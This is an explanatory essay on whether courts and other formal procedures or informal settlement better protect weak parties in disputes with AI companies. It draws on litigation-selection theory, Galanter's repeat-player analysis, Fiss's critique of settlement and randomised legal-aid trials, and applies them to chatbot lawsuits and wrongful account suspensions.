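# Do Formal Procedures or Informal Norms Better Protect Weak Parties in AI Disputes?

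## What counts as a formal or informal procedure, and who is the weak party?

People in a dispute with a company over an AI system can pursue it formally or informally. A formal procedure, such as a court case, has published rules, gives each side notice and a chance to offer evidence, and ends with a reasoned and usually binding decision by someone independent of both sides. Informal resolution covers everything people do without such rules, including negotiating, bringing in a mediator, asking someone in authority to use discretion, and complaining in public in the hope that the company cares about its reputation. Legal scholars have argued since at least the 1970s about which of these better serves the weaker side, mostly with patients, employees and small debtors in mind. People in disputes with AI companies are now in much the same position.

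### Three disputes

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, alleging that defects in the app caused the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a case-by-case reading of the court dockets. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as a lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. In January 2026, before any trial, the parties reported a mediated settlement in principle. Garcia dismissed the case "with prejudice" in October 2026, meaning she cannot bring it again. The docket does not include the settlement terms. Moen found that, as of late October 2026, no court had held any chatbot company liable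 for a death or an injury. Families continue to sue. That month Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that litigates for them, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The suspended creator's dispute is invented and deliberately ordinary. A woman earns $3,000 a month from cooking videos on a large platform. The platform's automated moderation system marks one video as dangerous and suspends her account. The email she receives names a policy but not the video, and includes an appeals link.

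Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, lost access to the AI model Claude in April 2026. Automated safeguards run by Claude's developer, Anthropic, had suspended more than 60 of Belo's accounts by mistake, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's register of AI incidents. The message to Belo mentioned a breach of the usage policy without saying which rule or how, and offered a Google Form as the only way to appeal. Patricio Molina, a Belo executive, complained on X. Access came back after 15 hours, and the only explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) does not establish whether the form or the publicity restored access.

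### What makes a procedure formal

Formality consists of six features, and a procedure can have some without the others. Published rules let people know beforehand what counts as a violation and how the process will run. A claimant who gets notice and reasons learns what the other side holds against her and, at the end, why she won or lost. Belo was given only the name of a policy, which is notice of a sort but not a reason. Access to evidence lets a claimant see what the other side knows, if necessary through the compulsory exchange of documents that American courts call "discovery". An independent decider gains nothing from either outcome. A binding result is one the loser must carry out, and a public record allows strangers to learn from the dispute.

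The table ranks eight common procedures roughly from most to least formal. A small-claims tribunal is a simplified court for modest sums, where people often appear without a lawyer. In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the judge, usually because a contract requires it. An ombudsman investigates complaints, normally free for the person complaining. An internal appeal is a review by the same company that made the decision. Practice varies by country, so the entries describe typical cases.

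| Procedure | Published rules | Notice and reasons | Access to evidence | Independent decider | Binding result | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | yes | yes | yes, by compulsion | yes | yes | yes |
| Small-claims tribunal | yes | yes, briefly | limited | yes | yes | partly |
| Arbitration | yes | usually | limited | mostly | yes | rarely |
| Ombudsman | yes | yes | ombudsman asks for the files | yes | varies | partly |
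| Internal appeal | partly | partly | rarely | no | on the company only | no |
| Mediation | few | no decision to explain | voluntary | mediator decides nothing | once both sign | no |
| Negotiation | no | no | voluntary | none | once both sign | no |
| Public complaint | no | no | no | none | no | yes |

A post on X, in the bottom row, has only one feature of formality: it is public, which arbitration usually is not. The European Union's Digital Services Act has added another procedure that mixes formal and informal features, the out-of-court dispute settlement body. It is independent of the platform but cannot bind it.

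Arbitration is a formal procedure, but it can run on terms written by the stronger party. Doe (2025), a mother who testified anonymously before a US Senate subcommittee, said that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration under a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, and that the contract capped the company's liability at $100. Arbitration would give her someone to decide the case and a binding result, but it would apply the company's terms, largely out of public view. A spokesperson denied that the company had offered her $100 or asserted that its liability stopped there, according to Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*.

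Internal appeals tend to have rules and a form, but no independence. On its help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, Anthropic invites banned users to log in and submit an appeal, after which its Safeguards team can look into the ban. The same team designs the detection systems that lead to bans. The reviews may still be good, since people do correct their own mistakes and the team can see data that no outsider has, but the user has no way to check.

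Even a court does not fully supply all six features. At the same hearing as Doe, Garcia (2025) said in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* that her lawyers had read her son's last messages but she could not, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. Character.AI's spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company had never denied her the chat logs. Whoever is right, the lawsuit gave her lawyers access to the messages, which a web form probably would not have done. Her dispute then moved down the scale, from a public court to a mediated settlement whose terms outsiders cannot read.

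How well a public complaint works depends heavily on who makes it. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* recounts from press coverage that Anthropic reinstated Peter Steinberger, the creator of the software OpenClaw, within hours of his suspension drawing public attention. In the forum post *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, an employee of an agricultural technology company, described a similar shutdown of about 70 accounts and wrote that the company had sent in the form and was still waiting a day later. These are anecdotes, and fame may not explain the difference, but the cooking creator would still be unwise to count on a public complaint.

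### Four kinds of weakness

A weak party has less money, information or experience than its opponent, or is less able to walk away. These disadvantages often occur together, but a procedure that makes up for one may do nothing about another.

Money pays for lawyers and experts, and it also helps a party withstand delay. Doe said that Character.AI had made clear she would be stuck in appeals for years unless she agreed to arbitrate. A company with a legal department can endure such a delay far more easily than a family can.

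In almost every AI dispute, the company knows more than the other party because it holds the logs and knows which detector fired. The creator is a partial exception because she knows her own videos better than any reviewer does, but she doesn't know which one was flagged.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished parties by experience, calling those who rarely have a given kind of dispute one-shotters and those who have many repeat players. Ordinary people are one-shotters for most legal problems. Galanter's *Afterword* (1975) cites a national survey that asked 2,064 Americans about the legal problems they had met in their lives. About a tenth had bought property four or more times, and about a tenth had received that many traffic tickets, but almost nobody had met any other problem that often.

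A party is dependent when it cannot leave. Belo's employees had built their daily work around Claude's integrations and their stored conversations. Belo was not so weak by the usual measures, since it had executives, presumably some money for lawyers, and someone who could attract attention on X. But its lawyers could not have obtained a court order in the 15 hours that counted. Garcia was in nearly the opposite position. She is a lawyer, and she could turn down any offer because she needed nothing further from Character.AI except evidence, which the company held.

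### What it means to protect someone

How well a procedure protects weak parties depends on four quantities. The first three are take-up (the share of wronged people who make a claim), the share of claimants who succeed, and the average value of what successful claimants receive after costs and delay. The product of these three is the average benefit per wronged person, including those who never complained. The fourth is the procedure's effect on the stronger party's later conduct, which determines how many people will need a remedy in the future.

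Suppose a wrongful suspension would otherwise last six months and cost the creator $18,000. If 2 in 100 such creators sue, 90% of them win, and each winner keeps $8,000 after legal costs, then the court is worth $144 to the average wronged creator. If 40 in 100 use the internal appeal, and it corrects half of the mistakes within a week, saving each reinstated creator about $17,000, then the appeal is worth $3,400 to the average wronged creator. These numbers are made up, but in many small disputes a procedure with excellent decisions does little good if hardly anyone uses it.

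Real figures for all four quantities are scarce. *Anthropic's Transparency Hub* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026. That is about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans, and about 10.6% of appeals succeeded. Neither number is quite the one needed. Take-up should count only people whose bans were undeserved, but many bans were surely deserved, and nobody outside the company can say how many were undeserved.

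The value of a remedy is often just as unclear. Garcia's settlement is confidential. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the week she dismissed her case, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company is looking for a buyer and that Disney has agreed to pay it $20 million for a licence. Even if people with open claims win in full, they can collect only what the company is able to pay.

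Later conduct is the hardest to measure. If a company quietly pays everyone who complains but changes nothing, its informal settlements help only those people. A published ruling can protect more people, but only if other companies take it seriously.

### Why win rates mislead

The easiest number to find about a procedure is usually its win rate. It is also a poor guide, because the disputes that reach a decision differ from those that do not. The classic account of this selection effect is by Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. They started from the fact that a trial happens only when the two sides cannot find a price that suits both. Say that *J* is the sum at stake, *p* the claimant's estimate of her chance of winning, and *d* the defendant's estimate of that same chance. Trial costs the two sides *C* in total, and settling costs them *S*. The claimant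 will accept no less than *p* × *J*, minus her trial costs, plus her settlement costs. The defendant will pay no more than *d* × *J*, plus its own trial costs, minus its own settlement costs. Her minimum exceeds its maximum when

*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains why close cases are more likely to go to trial. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, a trial would cost $40,000 and a settlement would cost $10,000. The case goes to trial only if the claimant's estimate of their chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than 30 percentage points. In a close case, a modest difference in how the sides read the facts can put the claimant's estimate at 50% and the defendant's at 16%, a gap of 34 points, so they go to trial. In a hopeless case, the same difference yields estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, a gap too small for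 a trial. Trials therefore consist mostly of close cases, and clear ones are rarely seen.

Priest and Klein also predicted that claimants would tend to win about half of all trials. Klerman and Lee judge that this prediction has not held up well, since most studies find a different rate. The basic point about selection has survived, including in newer models where one side knows more than the other. In those models, a well-informed defendant settles the cases it expects to lose and fights the rest, so claimants win less often at trial than they would if every case went that far. A chatbot company that has all the logs fits this description rather well.

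The evidence mostly supports selection, though not always in the same direction. In a study described by Klerman and Lee, Studdert and Mello had experts read malpractice files. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't. In thirteenth-century English private prosecutions, the pattern was reversed: juries found 82% of defendants guilty in cases that the parties fought, and 37% in cases they had tried to settle. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that New York settlements and trial awards had nearly the same average and spread, so selection may sometimes be small. They also showed that models with selection can fit the same data.

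A procedure can have the lower win rate and still be better for claimants, as an example using the malpractice rates shows. Suppose that 1,000 people each claim $10,000 from a company, and that the company wronged 600 of them. In court, 10% of the good claims (60) and 23% of the bad ones (92) go to trial. The judge gets every case right, so claimants win 60 of 152 trials, or 39%. Each winner keeps $7,000 after costs. The company settles the other 540 good claims for $8,000 each and pays nothing on the other 308 bad ones. On average, a wronged person receives $7,900.

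Suppose the same 1,000 people instead go to a free internal panel that decides every claim and pays winners in full. The panel recognises 70% of the good claims and mistakenly accepts 10% of the bad ones. It therefore upholds 460 of the 1,000 claims, a win rate of 46% compared with the court's 39%. But 180 of the 600 wronged people get nothing, and the average payment across all 600 is $7,000.

The result depends on the settlement price, and the panel would come out ahead if the company paid less than $7,000 to settle. That price depends largely on what both sides think a court would do, an influence lawyers call the shadow of the law.

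Anthropic's appeal figures should be read with the same caution. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3.3%. Six months later the rate was more than three times as high. Reviewers may have become more careful, or the automated bans less accurate. But the number of appeals had also grown nearly eightfold, and the new appellants may have had better cases.

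## Why can formal procedures favour the stronger party?

Selection also matters because the stronger party often does much of it. A company that faces the same kind of claim every month can settle some and fight others, while a person who sues once has only one case. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), Galanter built a theory of litigation on this difference. He assumed that judges apply the rules to everyone alike and asked who would still come out ahead. He offered his answers as conjectures, which researchers have been testing since.

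### What repeat players can do

Besides experience, Galanter's typical repeat player has little at stake in any one case and can think about the long run. A one-shotter's claim is usually either so large that she cannot bear to lose it, like a serious injury, or so small that enforcing it costs more than it would bring in. Most repeat players are richer than most one-shotters, but wealth does not define the categories, and a wealthy person facing a criminal charge is still a one-shotter.

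The repeat player's advantages begin before any dispute, because it writes the standard contract and decides which records to keep. The platform in the cooking creator's case drafted the terms she accepted and designed the notice that failed to name her video. Once a dispute starts, the company also spends less per case, because its lawyers can reuse a brief they refined in earlier suits, while hers must write one from scratch.

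Repeat players also get to know the people who run the institution. Galanter quotes Herbert Jacob's account of a court where creditors came to seize debtors' wages. The clerk scheduled one or two of the creditors who used the court most for each day, which evened out the office's work and saved those creditors trips. Jacob saw no other favouritism, but the clerk seemed more willing to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he had never met.

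Formal procedures can also favour the stronger party because it can better bear risk. A family with an even chance of winning $400,000 at trial has a claim worth $200,000 on average, but it may well accept $120,000 because it cannot afford to risk getting nothing. A company with a hundred such cases can expect to lose about fifty, so the uncertainty in any one of them hardly matters and it can hold out for the lower settlement. Galanter did see one offsetting advantage for the one-shotter. She has no future dealings with the company to protect, so she can fight as hard as she likes, provided she has the means to do damage and can convince the company that she will.

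Repeat players can also shape the rules. Galanter draws on Stewart Macaulay's study of American car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them for acting in bad faith. A manufacturer might spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would help it in every later case. It could settle with the dealers who had the best facts and fight the others. The dealers mostly wanted money, so they had little reason to refuse a settlement.

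Suppose ten users bring similar claims against a model developer, five of them strong and five weak. The developer settles the strong claims and takes the weak ones to judgment, winning four. Six of the ten claimants receive money, but four of the five published rulings favour the developer, and the next claimant's lawyer can read only the rulings. According to Epp (1999), in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"*, Albiston argued in 1999 that precedents can move in this way towards what repeat players want, even when one-shotters win their own disputes.

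The effect is weaker where claimants' lawyers tell each other what cases settle for, as Galanter had heard they did in car accident claims. Garcia's lawsuit fits the pattern only partly, because Character Technologies settled before trial but after the judge had publicly ruled that the app could count as a product. Lawyers for other families can cite that ruling.

### Claims that nobody files

Many weak parties never bring a case at all, often for simple economic reasons. If *p* is the chance of winning, *J* the amount at stake and *C* the cost of claiming, it pays to file only when

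*p* × *J* > *C*

Suppose a company wrongly charges 50,000 users $200 each. Each user has a 60% chance of winning a claim and would spend $150 on fees, paperwork and time off work. The expected award is $120, so a user who files loses $30 on average. Nobody files, and the company keeps $10 million, although it would have lost most of the cases. Users would gain on average only if their chance of winning were above 75%, and even a user who was certain to win would gain just $50.

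If the users sue together, the case costs $1.5 million because it needs experts and better lawyers. Each user's share is $30, so the claim is worth $90 to each of them after costs and $4.5 million to the group. With fewer than 12,500 users, the case would cost more than its expected return. If courts enforce a contract term that waives joint claims, every user is back to losing $30.

Another fix is to make a losing company repay the user's costs. A user would then spend $150 for a 60% chance of $350, which is worth $210 on average.

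People don't always calculate like this. Some sue on principle, though they may be rare in consumer disputes. Galanter cites a survey in the Detroit area that asked people how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Only 4% of those with a problem over an expensive purchase had wanted justice or their legal rights, compared with 31% of those who had faced discrimination.

Suing together also changes the company's position. If 50,000 people sued separately, it could expect to lose about 30,000 cases and budget for them, but if they sue together, it has a 60% chance of losing $10 million at once. Galanter saw the class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, as a way to put so much at stake in one case that a repeat player can't rely on its average result over many. Opponents object to this pressure, and one he quotes argued that a firm with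 $1 billion in assets, facing a $2 billion class claim, will tend to settle however slim the claimants' chances. Class actions may therefore lead to payments for bad claims as well as good ones.

### Who wins on appeal

Researchers have tested Galanter's theory largely through party-capability studies, which count who wins in appeal courts. These studies usually compare individuals with companies and governments, because court records rarely show how rich or experienced a party is. Epp judged the advantage of organisations over individuals to be among the most consistent findings in the study of law and society.

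Haynie, Randazzo and Sheehan (2024) extended the test to six countries in *Does privilege prevail?*, using more than 15,000 decisions from 1970 to 2000 by the highest courts of Australia, Canada, India, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They explained in UVA Press' *Authors' Corner* that national governments had a substantial advantage and individuals were often at a significant disadvantage. Businesses that spent more were significantly more likely to win. The results varied by country and area of law.

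Selection also distorts win rates on appeal, as figures that Galanter took from a study of the US Supreme Court show. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, approved an appeal in only a tenth of the defeats that the government could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70% of the appeals it brought, barely more than the two-thirds that appellants won in general. But when someone else appealed against it, the government won 56% of the time, while the average party in that position won only about a third. Some of that gap probably arose because opponents appealed weak cases. That part of the gap still reflects an advantage of the kind Galanter described, but it isn't evidence that the judges favoured the government.

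Epp reports that some national high courts have instead systematically helped weaker parties, because their judges have more freedom to make policy than lower-court judges do. It is less clear whether the weaker parties who win can then get lower courts to follow those rulings.

### When only one side turns up

In American debt-collection suits, the court often hears from only one side. The company suing is typically a bank or a debt buyer, a firm that buys unpaid debts from the original lender. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) found that over the previous decade, in places with data, courts had resolved more than 70% of these suits by default judgment, meaning the company won because the person sued did not respond. Fewer than 10% of the people sued had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies did.

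Companies that sue over debts are repeat players on a huge scale. Americans faced up to 4.7 million debt suits in 2022, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025). Ten companies filed 80% of Connecticut's debt suits in 2024, up from 64% in 2019. One debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of the 2025 suits in the four states with data, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). The number of suits is still rising, and researchers at the National Center for State Courts suspect that AI has contributed by making complaints easier to produce.

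The procedure keeps some debtors away from court. In many states they cannot simply turn up and explain, as David McClendon of the consulting firm January Advisors wrote in a post quoted by The Journalist's Resource. They must first file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, sometimes with a fee of hundreds of dollars. In states with data, about half of the suits have been for less than $2,000, so the expense can be too high for the amount at stake and stop debtors from defending themselves, just as it stops people with small claims from suing. In California, even tiny debts generally stay out of the small-claims courts because collectors use lawyers, according to Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*. Debtors must then use the ordinary civil courts, where 95% to 99% of them have no lawyer.

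Formal procedure gives a debtor published rules, notice, an independent judge and a public record, but if she doesn't answer the lawsuit, the court may enter judgment against her without anyone having examined the claim. Many people who default probably do owe the money, and nobody knows how many would have won if they had answered. A judgment, right or wrong, lets the company take part of the debtor's wages, and in 35 states it can last for at least ten years.

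Individuals who win seem to get less out of a judgment. Galanter cites a 1974 survey of 195 people who had won in two Manhattan small-claims courts. Only half of those with a judgment collected it, compared with 82% of those who settled.

### Does a lawyer even things up?

If formal procedures favour the stronger party because only that party has a lawyer, giving the other side one should help. Debtors with lawyers do win or settle more often, but they may also have better cases or more determination. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of studies that compared people with and without lawyers, and rejected almost all of them for reasons like these. Legal aid offices have to turn many people away, so the researchers instead ran trials in which they chose at random whom to offer help.

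One trial involved 207 people in Massachusetts with hearings about unemployment benefits. Students at a Harvard Law School clinic offered to represent 78 of them, and 76% of those people won, compared with 72% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from a 6-point loss to a 16-point gain. The offers also delayed decisions by about two weeks, which probably left some people waiting longer for money they were owed. Some people without an offer may have found a lawyer elsewhere, which would make the comparison less clear. Still, the 72% success rate suggests that ordinary people can manage some formal hearings fairly well.

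Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, studied 184 households facing eviction, most of whose lawsuits ended up in a specialised Housing Court. All the households got some instruction and help with forms. In addition, 85 were offered a lawyer for the whole case, and the other 99 could use a lawyer for the day, who helped only with negotiation and mediation at the courthouse. The first group received about 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time on average and the second about 1.7, but the researchers found no significant difference in who kept their homes or in any other outcome they measured. The trial was small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

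The same team got a very different result in an ordinary Massachusetts District Court. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013) reported in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* that about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those who were not.

One likely reason is that the Housing Court left lawyers little to do. J-PAL, a research network that runs and reviews randomised trials, notes in *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* that a housing specialist led the mediation there forcefully and that the judge encouraged settlement. Only seven of the 137 disputes that became lawsuits had a hearing with evidence. But J-PAL also points out that the lawyers for the day may simply have been good.

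Greiner and colleagues saw a precedent in a 1972 trial, in which Stapleton and Teitelbaum offered lawyers to young people in two juvenile courts. In one court, the offer cut the share found delinquent from 56% to 40%. In the other it had no visible effect, and Stapleton and Teitelbaum blamed that court's informality, which let the judges discourage lawyers from insisting on their clients' rights. If they were right, formal rules hurt people without lawyers but help good lawyers defend their clients, though two pairs of courts are limited evidence for such a general claim.

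Lawyers made the largest difference where the procedure itself was the obstacle. In *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, Greiner, Degnan and colleagues (2021) studied 311 people who wanted a divorce, giving some of them access to a free lawyer and the others minimal help. Three years later, 46% of those given access to a lawyer had ended their marriages, compared with 9% of the others.

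All these trials leave out the people who fare worst in debt cases, because the participants had already looked for help. In the Housing Court trial, only one tenant lost by failing to appear, whereas most debt defendants never respond to the lawsuit. Lawyers who wait for clients to call will not reach these defendants.

### Organise the parties first

Galanter considered four kinds of reform: better rules, more capable courts, more lawyers and better-organised parties. He expected better rules alone to do little, because weak parties often already have good rules but lack the means to use them. In one of his examples, tenants in Detroit's landlord-tenant court gained new defences, such as their landlord's breach of duty, but raised them in about 3% of cases. Landlords still got everything they asked for in 97% of cases.

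The same may be happening in debt law. In 2026 Virginia and Washington began requiring documents showing that a debt collector is suing the right person for the right amount. Connecticut, California and Minnesota already had similar requirements, but research there suggests that courts may not be checking the documents properly.

Courts could do more of the work they now leave to the parties. The Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on using AI to review debt claims. In early evaluations, people who reviewed documents with AI made 53% fewer errors and took a third less time than people who worked without it. Galanter's example was California's Industrial Accident Commission, which in its early days told injured workers about their rights and filed their applications for them. He doubted that agencies would keep doing this, because American ones tend to go back to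 waiting for the parties to act.

Galanter put the most weight on organising the weaker parties. A trade union, a tenants' association or a civil rights group can become a repeat player itself. It can pool small claims, refuse a settlement to get a court ruling, and then check whether people obey the ruling. He therefore most valued rule changes that help people organise or that raise their opponents' costs, such as class actions and awards of legal fees.

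Organising has its own problems. A group that picks cases to advance a cause may not suit a client who would rather take the money. Large, scattered groups are also hard to organise. The 50,000 overcharged users do not know one another, and only the company has a list of them.

Epp, looking back after 25 years, thought that organising had helped some one-shotters, though the truly poor were as far behind as ever. Legal aid lawyers, for instance, had helped to establish a right to housing in some states, and experienced representatives improved people's chances before administrative tribunals even when they were not lawyers. But as employees became better able to threaten discrimination claims, large employers adapted by handling more of these disputes internally, with mediators who came almost entirely from management.

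## Why can informal settlement favour the stronger party?

Even if courts favour companies that use them all the time, weak parties may not do better by settling. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) argues that power is at least as unequal in a negotiation as in a courtroom. Fiss was responding to the many American judges and academics who recommended settlement in the early 1980s, and to a 1983 change to the federal rules that made it an official aim of pre-trial conferences. He compared settlement to plea bargaining in criminal cases, where defendants often consent under pressure and the backlog shrinks whether or not anyone gets justice. He didn't want to force people to go to trial, but he wanted judges to stop counting every settlement as a success.

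### What a weak party will accept

Fiss argued that wealth affects the terms of a settlement, whatever the merits of the claim. A poor claimant may lack the information to predict what a court would award. She may need money so badly that she knowingly takes less than her claim is worth. She may also be unable to pay for a lawsuit, particularly if the other side raises her costs by demanding documents and testimony.

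The standard way to work out how much this matters comes from *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), which studies divorcing couples. These couples rarely need a judge to decide anything, but they still bargain with a judge's likely decision in mind. Each side's bargaining chips are what a court would give it.

Suppose the cooking creator has a claim against the platform with an expected award of $6,000. A lawsuit would cost her $2,000 in legal costs and the platform $3,000. Suing would leave her with $4,000 on average, so she will accept nothing less. The platform would lose $9,000 on average, so it will pay up to that. Any figure in between suits both better than a trial. If they settle at the midpoint, she gets $6,500, which is more than the claim is worth, because the platform saves more in legal costs by settling than she does.

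Now suppose that her rent is due, an award would take two years to arrive, and money that far off is worth only 60% as much to her as money today. Her lawyer still wants paying now. Suing is then worth

0.6 × $6,000 − $2,000 = $1,600

She will accept $1,600 if she has to. The platform would still pay up to $9,000, so the midpoint between the two falls only to $5,300, but a platform that knows about the rent has little reason to offer that much. If it can also add $1,600 to her costs with motions and document requests, suing is worth nothing to her, and she can no longer credibly threaten it.

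Fiss argued that a defendant can subtract the claimant's expected trial costs from its offer, so she pays for the litigation even though she avoids it. But she loses the full amount only if they settle at the bottom of the range, and she could also demand a share of the $3,000 that the platform saves. Mnookin and Kornhauser argued more carefully that the party better able to bear the costs has the advantage. Fiss accepted that rich defendants are sometimes in a hurry too, but doubted that this happened often.

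A lawyer who takes a share of the winnings and charges nothing upfront would help the creator. With a one-third fee, the lowest settlement she would accept rises from $1,600 to $3,600, of which she keeps $2,400. But a third of $6,000 would only cover the $2,000 cost of the lawsuit, so hardly any lawyer would take the case. Fiss also objected that such fees only transfer the power to exploit a poor claimant from the defendant to her lawyer.

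Informal settlement can also favour a party whose threat to sue is believable. In one of Mnookin and Kornhauser's examples, a couple must divide shares worth $10,000. A court would certainly give each of them half, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. The husband threatens to sue unless his wife accepts $4,500. She should normally ignore him, because a trial would leave him with $4,000, while her offer of an equal split would give him $5,000. She might give in if she thought he was spiteful enough to sue anyway. A repeat player can make such a threat believable without spite, because claimants know that it has overspent on earlier cases, as Macaulay's car manufacturers did.

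### When the law is unclear or absent

The clarity of the law also affects what people settle for. Mnookin and Kornhauser compared two rules on child custody. One gives each parent half the child's time. The other requires the judge to decide in the child's best interests, which they treat as giving each parent an even chance of winning custody or getting only occasional visits. Both rules treat mothers and fathers alike, but the second disadvantages the parent who is less willing to gamble. Vague rules also favour the better negotiator, and a person may need a lawyer just to find out what her bargaining chips are.

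Unclear law therefore hurts weak parties even in disputes that no judge hears. When a court resolves a legal question, it can improve the offers made to people who never sue. The ruling in Garcia's case probably did this for other families, but this is hard to check because most chatbot settlements are confidential.

The law affects a negotiation only if the people in it have some idea what the law provides. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law* used interviews with recently divorced men and women to test the hypothesis that the law's influence depends on how people frame their claims, how lawyers take part and where people get their information. Someone who asks a platform for help with her account may never learn that she could have complained that the platform had broken its contract.

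A claimant with no enforceable right is in a much worse position. Suppose the platform's terms validly let it suspend anyone for any reason. The creator can't gain anything by suing, so she will accept any offer above zero, and the platform only has to pay what her goodwill or silence is worth to it. If her complaint would cost it $300 in lost business, she can expect at most $300, even if she has lost $18,000. Mnookin and Kornhauser point out that people do keep promises no court would enforce, because they have pledged their reputation or value a future relationship. But a platform with millions of creators may not value its relationship with this one very much.

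### What a settlement leaves undone

Fiss would object to settlement even if the parties were equally rich and well informed, because the people who agree to a settlement are often not the people it affects. Lawyers and insurers may settle on terms that suit them better than they suit the client. In a class action, a few people appoint themselves to speak for thousands who may never have heard of the case. A judge must approve the deal but cannot ask all those people, so the judge compares it with the judgment a trial might have produced. By then both sides want the deal approved, so neither has any reason to show the judge its flaws.

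A settlement can also be hard to enforce or change later. Suppose a chatbot company agrees to a court order requiring age checks, and five years later asks the judge to drop them because the product is safer. The judge would have heard no evidence about how dangerous it was originally. In a case Fiss describes, a judge in 1960 had to reconstruct what dangers the American meat-packing industry had posed in 1920, because the companies had consented to an order without a trial. Fiss adds that courts hesitate to punish people for breaking an order that rests only on a bargain.

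Fiss's broadest objection was that courts exist to interpret the law and cannot do so if the parties settle. Rule-makers were then considering making anyone who rejected a settlement offer and did worse at trial pay the other side's legal fees. Fiss imagined a worker who turns down $5,000 from an employer and wins $1,000 plus an order to stop discriminating. The order might be worth a great deal to his colleagues, but if the court valued it at less than $4,000 to him, he could owe the employer's fees. Galanter had already explained why a company would settle to avoid bad precedents, but Fiss's objection applies even when neither side settled for that reason, because the public still loses a ruling.

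Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer replied in *For Reconciliation* (1985) that Fiss had misunderstood what many supporters of mediation wanted. These supporters hoped people would repair damaged relationships, often with the help of a religious or local community, and did not think justice comes mainly from the government. This is a good answer for neighbours, and perhaps for a developer and a business customer who expect to keep working together. It is harder to apply to the creator, who has never dealt with a person at the platform.

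In the Manhattan survey that Galanter cited, people who settled were much more likely to collect their money than people who won a judgment. Fiss was inclined to discount this advantage, suggesting that defendants may comply more often simply because settlements ask less of them. He may well be right, but on the survey's figures, even a person who was sure of winning would do better on average by settling for anything above about 61% of the judgment.

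In *Most Cases Settle* (1994), Galanter and Mia Cahill concluded that settlement is not inherently better or worse than a court decision, and that judges should worry about the quality of the settlements they encourage. The creator's claim could settle for $6,500 or $1,600, and a court that counted only cleared cases would treat both outcomes as equally successful.

### Keeping complaints small

In *The Contradictions of Informal Justice* (1982), the sociologist of law Richard Abel argued that informal institutions deal with complaints one at a time and so discourage people from seeing them as a shared problem. The anthropologist Laura Nader similarly argued, from a study of Americans' consumer complaints, that a company can satisfy one customer who complains and keep selling the faulty product. She later criticised what she called "harmony ideology", the belief that conflict is bad in itself,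 because it makes the person who complains look like the problem.

Suppose a company overcharges 50,000 users by $200 each and refunds only those who email to complain. If 2% do, it refunds $200,000 and keeps $9.8 million. The 1,000 people who get their money back are also the angriest and best informed, so they were the most likely to organise a joint lawsuit or go to a regulator.

The argument depends on what the users who accepted refunds would have done otherwise. If they would not have organised, the refunds are pure gain, because no user could profitably sue alone. Abel and Nader give good reasons to expect informal procedures to dampen collective action, but they do not measure how often this happens. Abel himself thought that informal justice appealed to worthwhile values, including equal access for people who could never afford to go to court.

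### Prejudice in a private room

Informal settings may also make it easier for people to act on prejudice. In *Fairness and Formality*, Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985) reviewed social science research and concluded that alternatives to court were likely to increase the risk of prejudiced behaviour, especially towards people with little power. They argue that many people hold prejudices but also sincerely believe in equal treatment, and that the setting affects which of the two guides them. The robes, flag and rules about who may speak in a courtroom remind people of the official commitment to equality. Court rules also limit what a biased person can do, because a party can object to irrelevant remarks, challenge a juror or appeal. A private conversation about a personal matter has few of these restraints.

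Delgado and colleagues proposed ways to reduce the risk of prejudice while keeping informal settlement fast and inexpensive. An online appeal might reduce that risk by accident if the reviewer can't tell who is appealing. This wouldn't help the cooking creator, because her reviewer would see her in the video.

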